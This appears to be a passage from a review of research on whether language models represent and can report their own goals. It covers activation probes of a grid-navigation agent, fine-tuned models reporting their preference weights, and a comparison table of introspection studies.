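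*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* mostly concerns decoding. The experimenters gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key but no door, so that the key was useless, 75 per cent of the model's mistaken moves took it towards the key.

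The experimenters then trained classifiers on the model's activations from before it began to reason about its move. The better classifier identified about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly, and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Another decoder predicted the next ten moves. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first move right 40 per cent of the time and the first four moves right 13 per cent of the time, compared with 25 and 0.4 per cent for random guessing. Using activations from after the reasoning, its accuracy rose to 54 per cent for the first move but fell to 9 per cent for the first four, which may mean that the activations now represented the next step more strongly than the longer route.

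In grids of 11 by 11 squares, 74 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the blurred map that the classifier recovered had been accurate. Some wrong moves would fit almost any blurred map by chance, but the figure suggests that the model was often pursuing the right goal with poor information about where things were.

The goal square was already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations shows that the model encoded its input. The rest of the network may not be able to use information that a trained classifier can extract, so whether the encoding guided the moves is a separate question, which the paper leaves to future work. A retargeting test could help answer it. An experimenter would change the activations so that the classifier placed the goal in another corner, then see whether the model went there while still avoiding the walls.

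Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) studied reporting. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights, which set how much each attribute of an option counts. In a choice between flats, for example, the value of each flat might be

value = 0.6 × quiet + 0.3 × space + 0.1 × light.

As Lindsey describes the study, the models could then report their weights accurately, and further training improved the reports. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge about what people want in a flat. They also couldn't have inferred them from their past choices, which they weren't shown.

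This is the best evidence here that a model can report something about its own goals. Singh and colleagues considered the controls against inference from the input strong, but Plunkett and colleagues themselves noted that the reports might come from stored self-knowledge and not from monitoring a decision as it happens. Fine-tuning could have taught a model both to favour quiet flats and, separately, that it favours them. One could test this by altering the part of the network that drives the choices. If the choices changed but the report didn't, the two would have separate sources. The model could still use the stored fact, for instance to predict its choices, but only while the fact remained true.

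In the table, the last column gives the kind of access that each result supports, whether or not it counts as introspection.

| Study | Target | Comparison | Result | Access supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Sampling temperature | None | Correct in selected examples | Indirect, through the model's own text |
| Song and colleagues | Sampling temperature | Other models with the same text | No advantage, and no better than guessing | None shown |
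| Binder and colleagues | The model's own answers in hypothetical cases | Other models trained to predict them | Small advantage on short tasks | Limited access to possible outputs |
| Lindsey, inserted concepts | A changed internal state | Trials with nothing inserted | About 20 per cent detected and named at best, with no false alarms in 100 trials | Unreliable access to an unusual state |
| Lindsey, disowned text | Whether the model meant its reply | Other concepts, and insertion after the reply | A matching concept inserted beforehand made the model disown the word less often | Some access to a state from before the output |
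| Singh and colleagues | Source of a disturbance | Manipulated prompts | Models failed to tell prompts from insertions | At most, access to the fact that something is unusual |
| Aoki and colleagues | A hidden score based on activations | Reversed and random scoring | 45 of 120 tests significant, with small effects | No reliable control shown |
| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* | Goal position and planned moves | Random guessing, for the moves | Decoders recovered a rough map and part of the plan | Access for the experimenter, with use by the model untested |
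| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights behind choices | The randomly generated weights | Accurate reports, which improved with training | Access to facts about its goals, perhaps stored separately |
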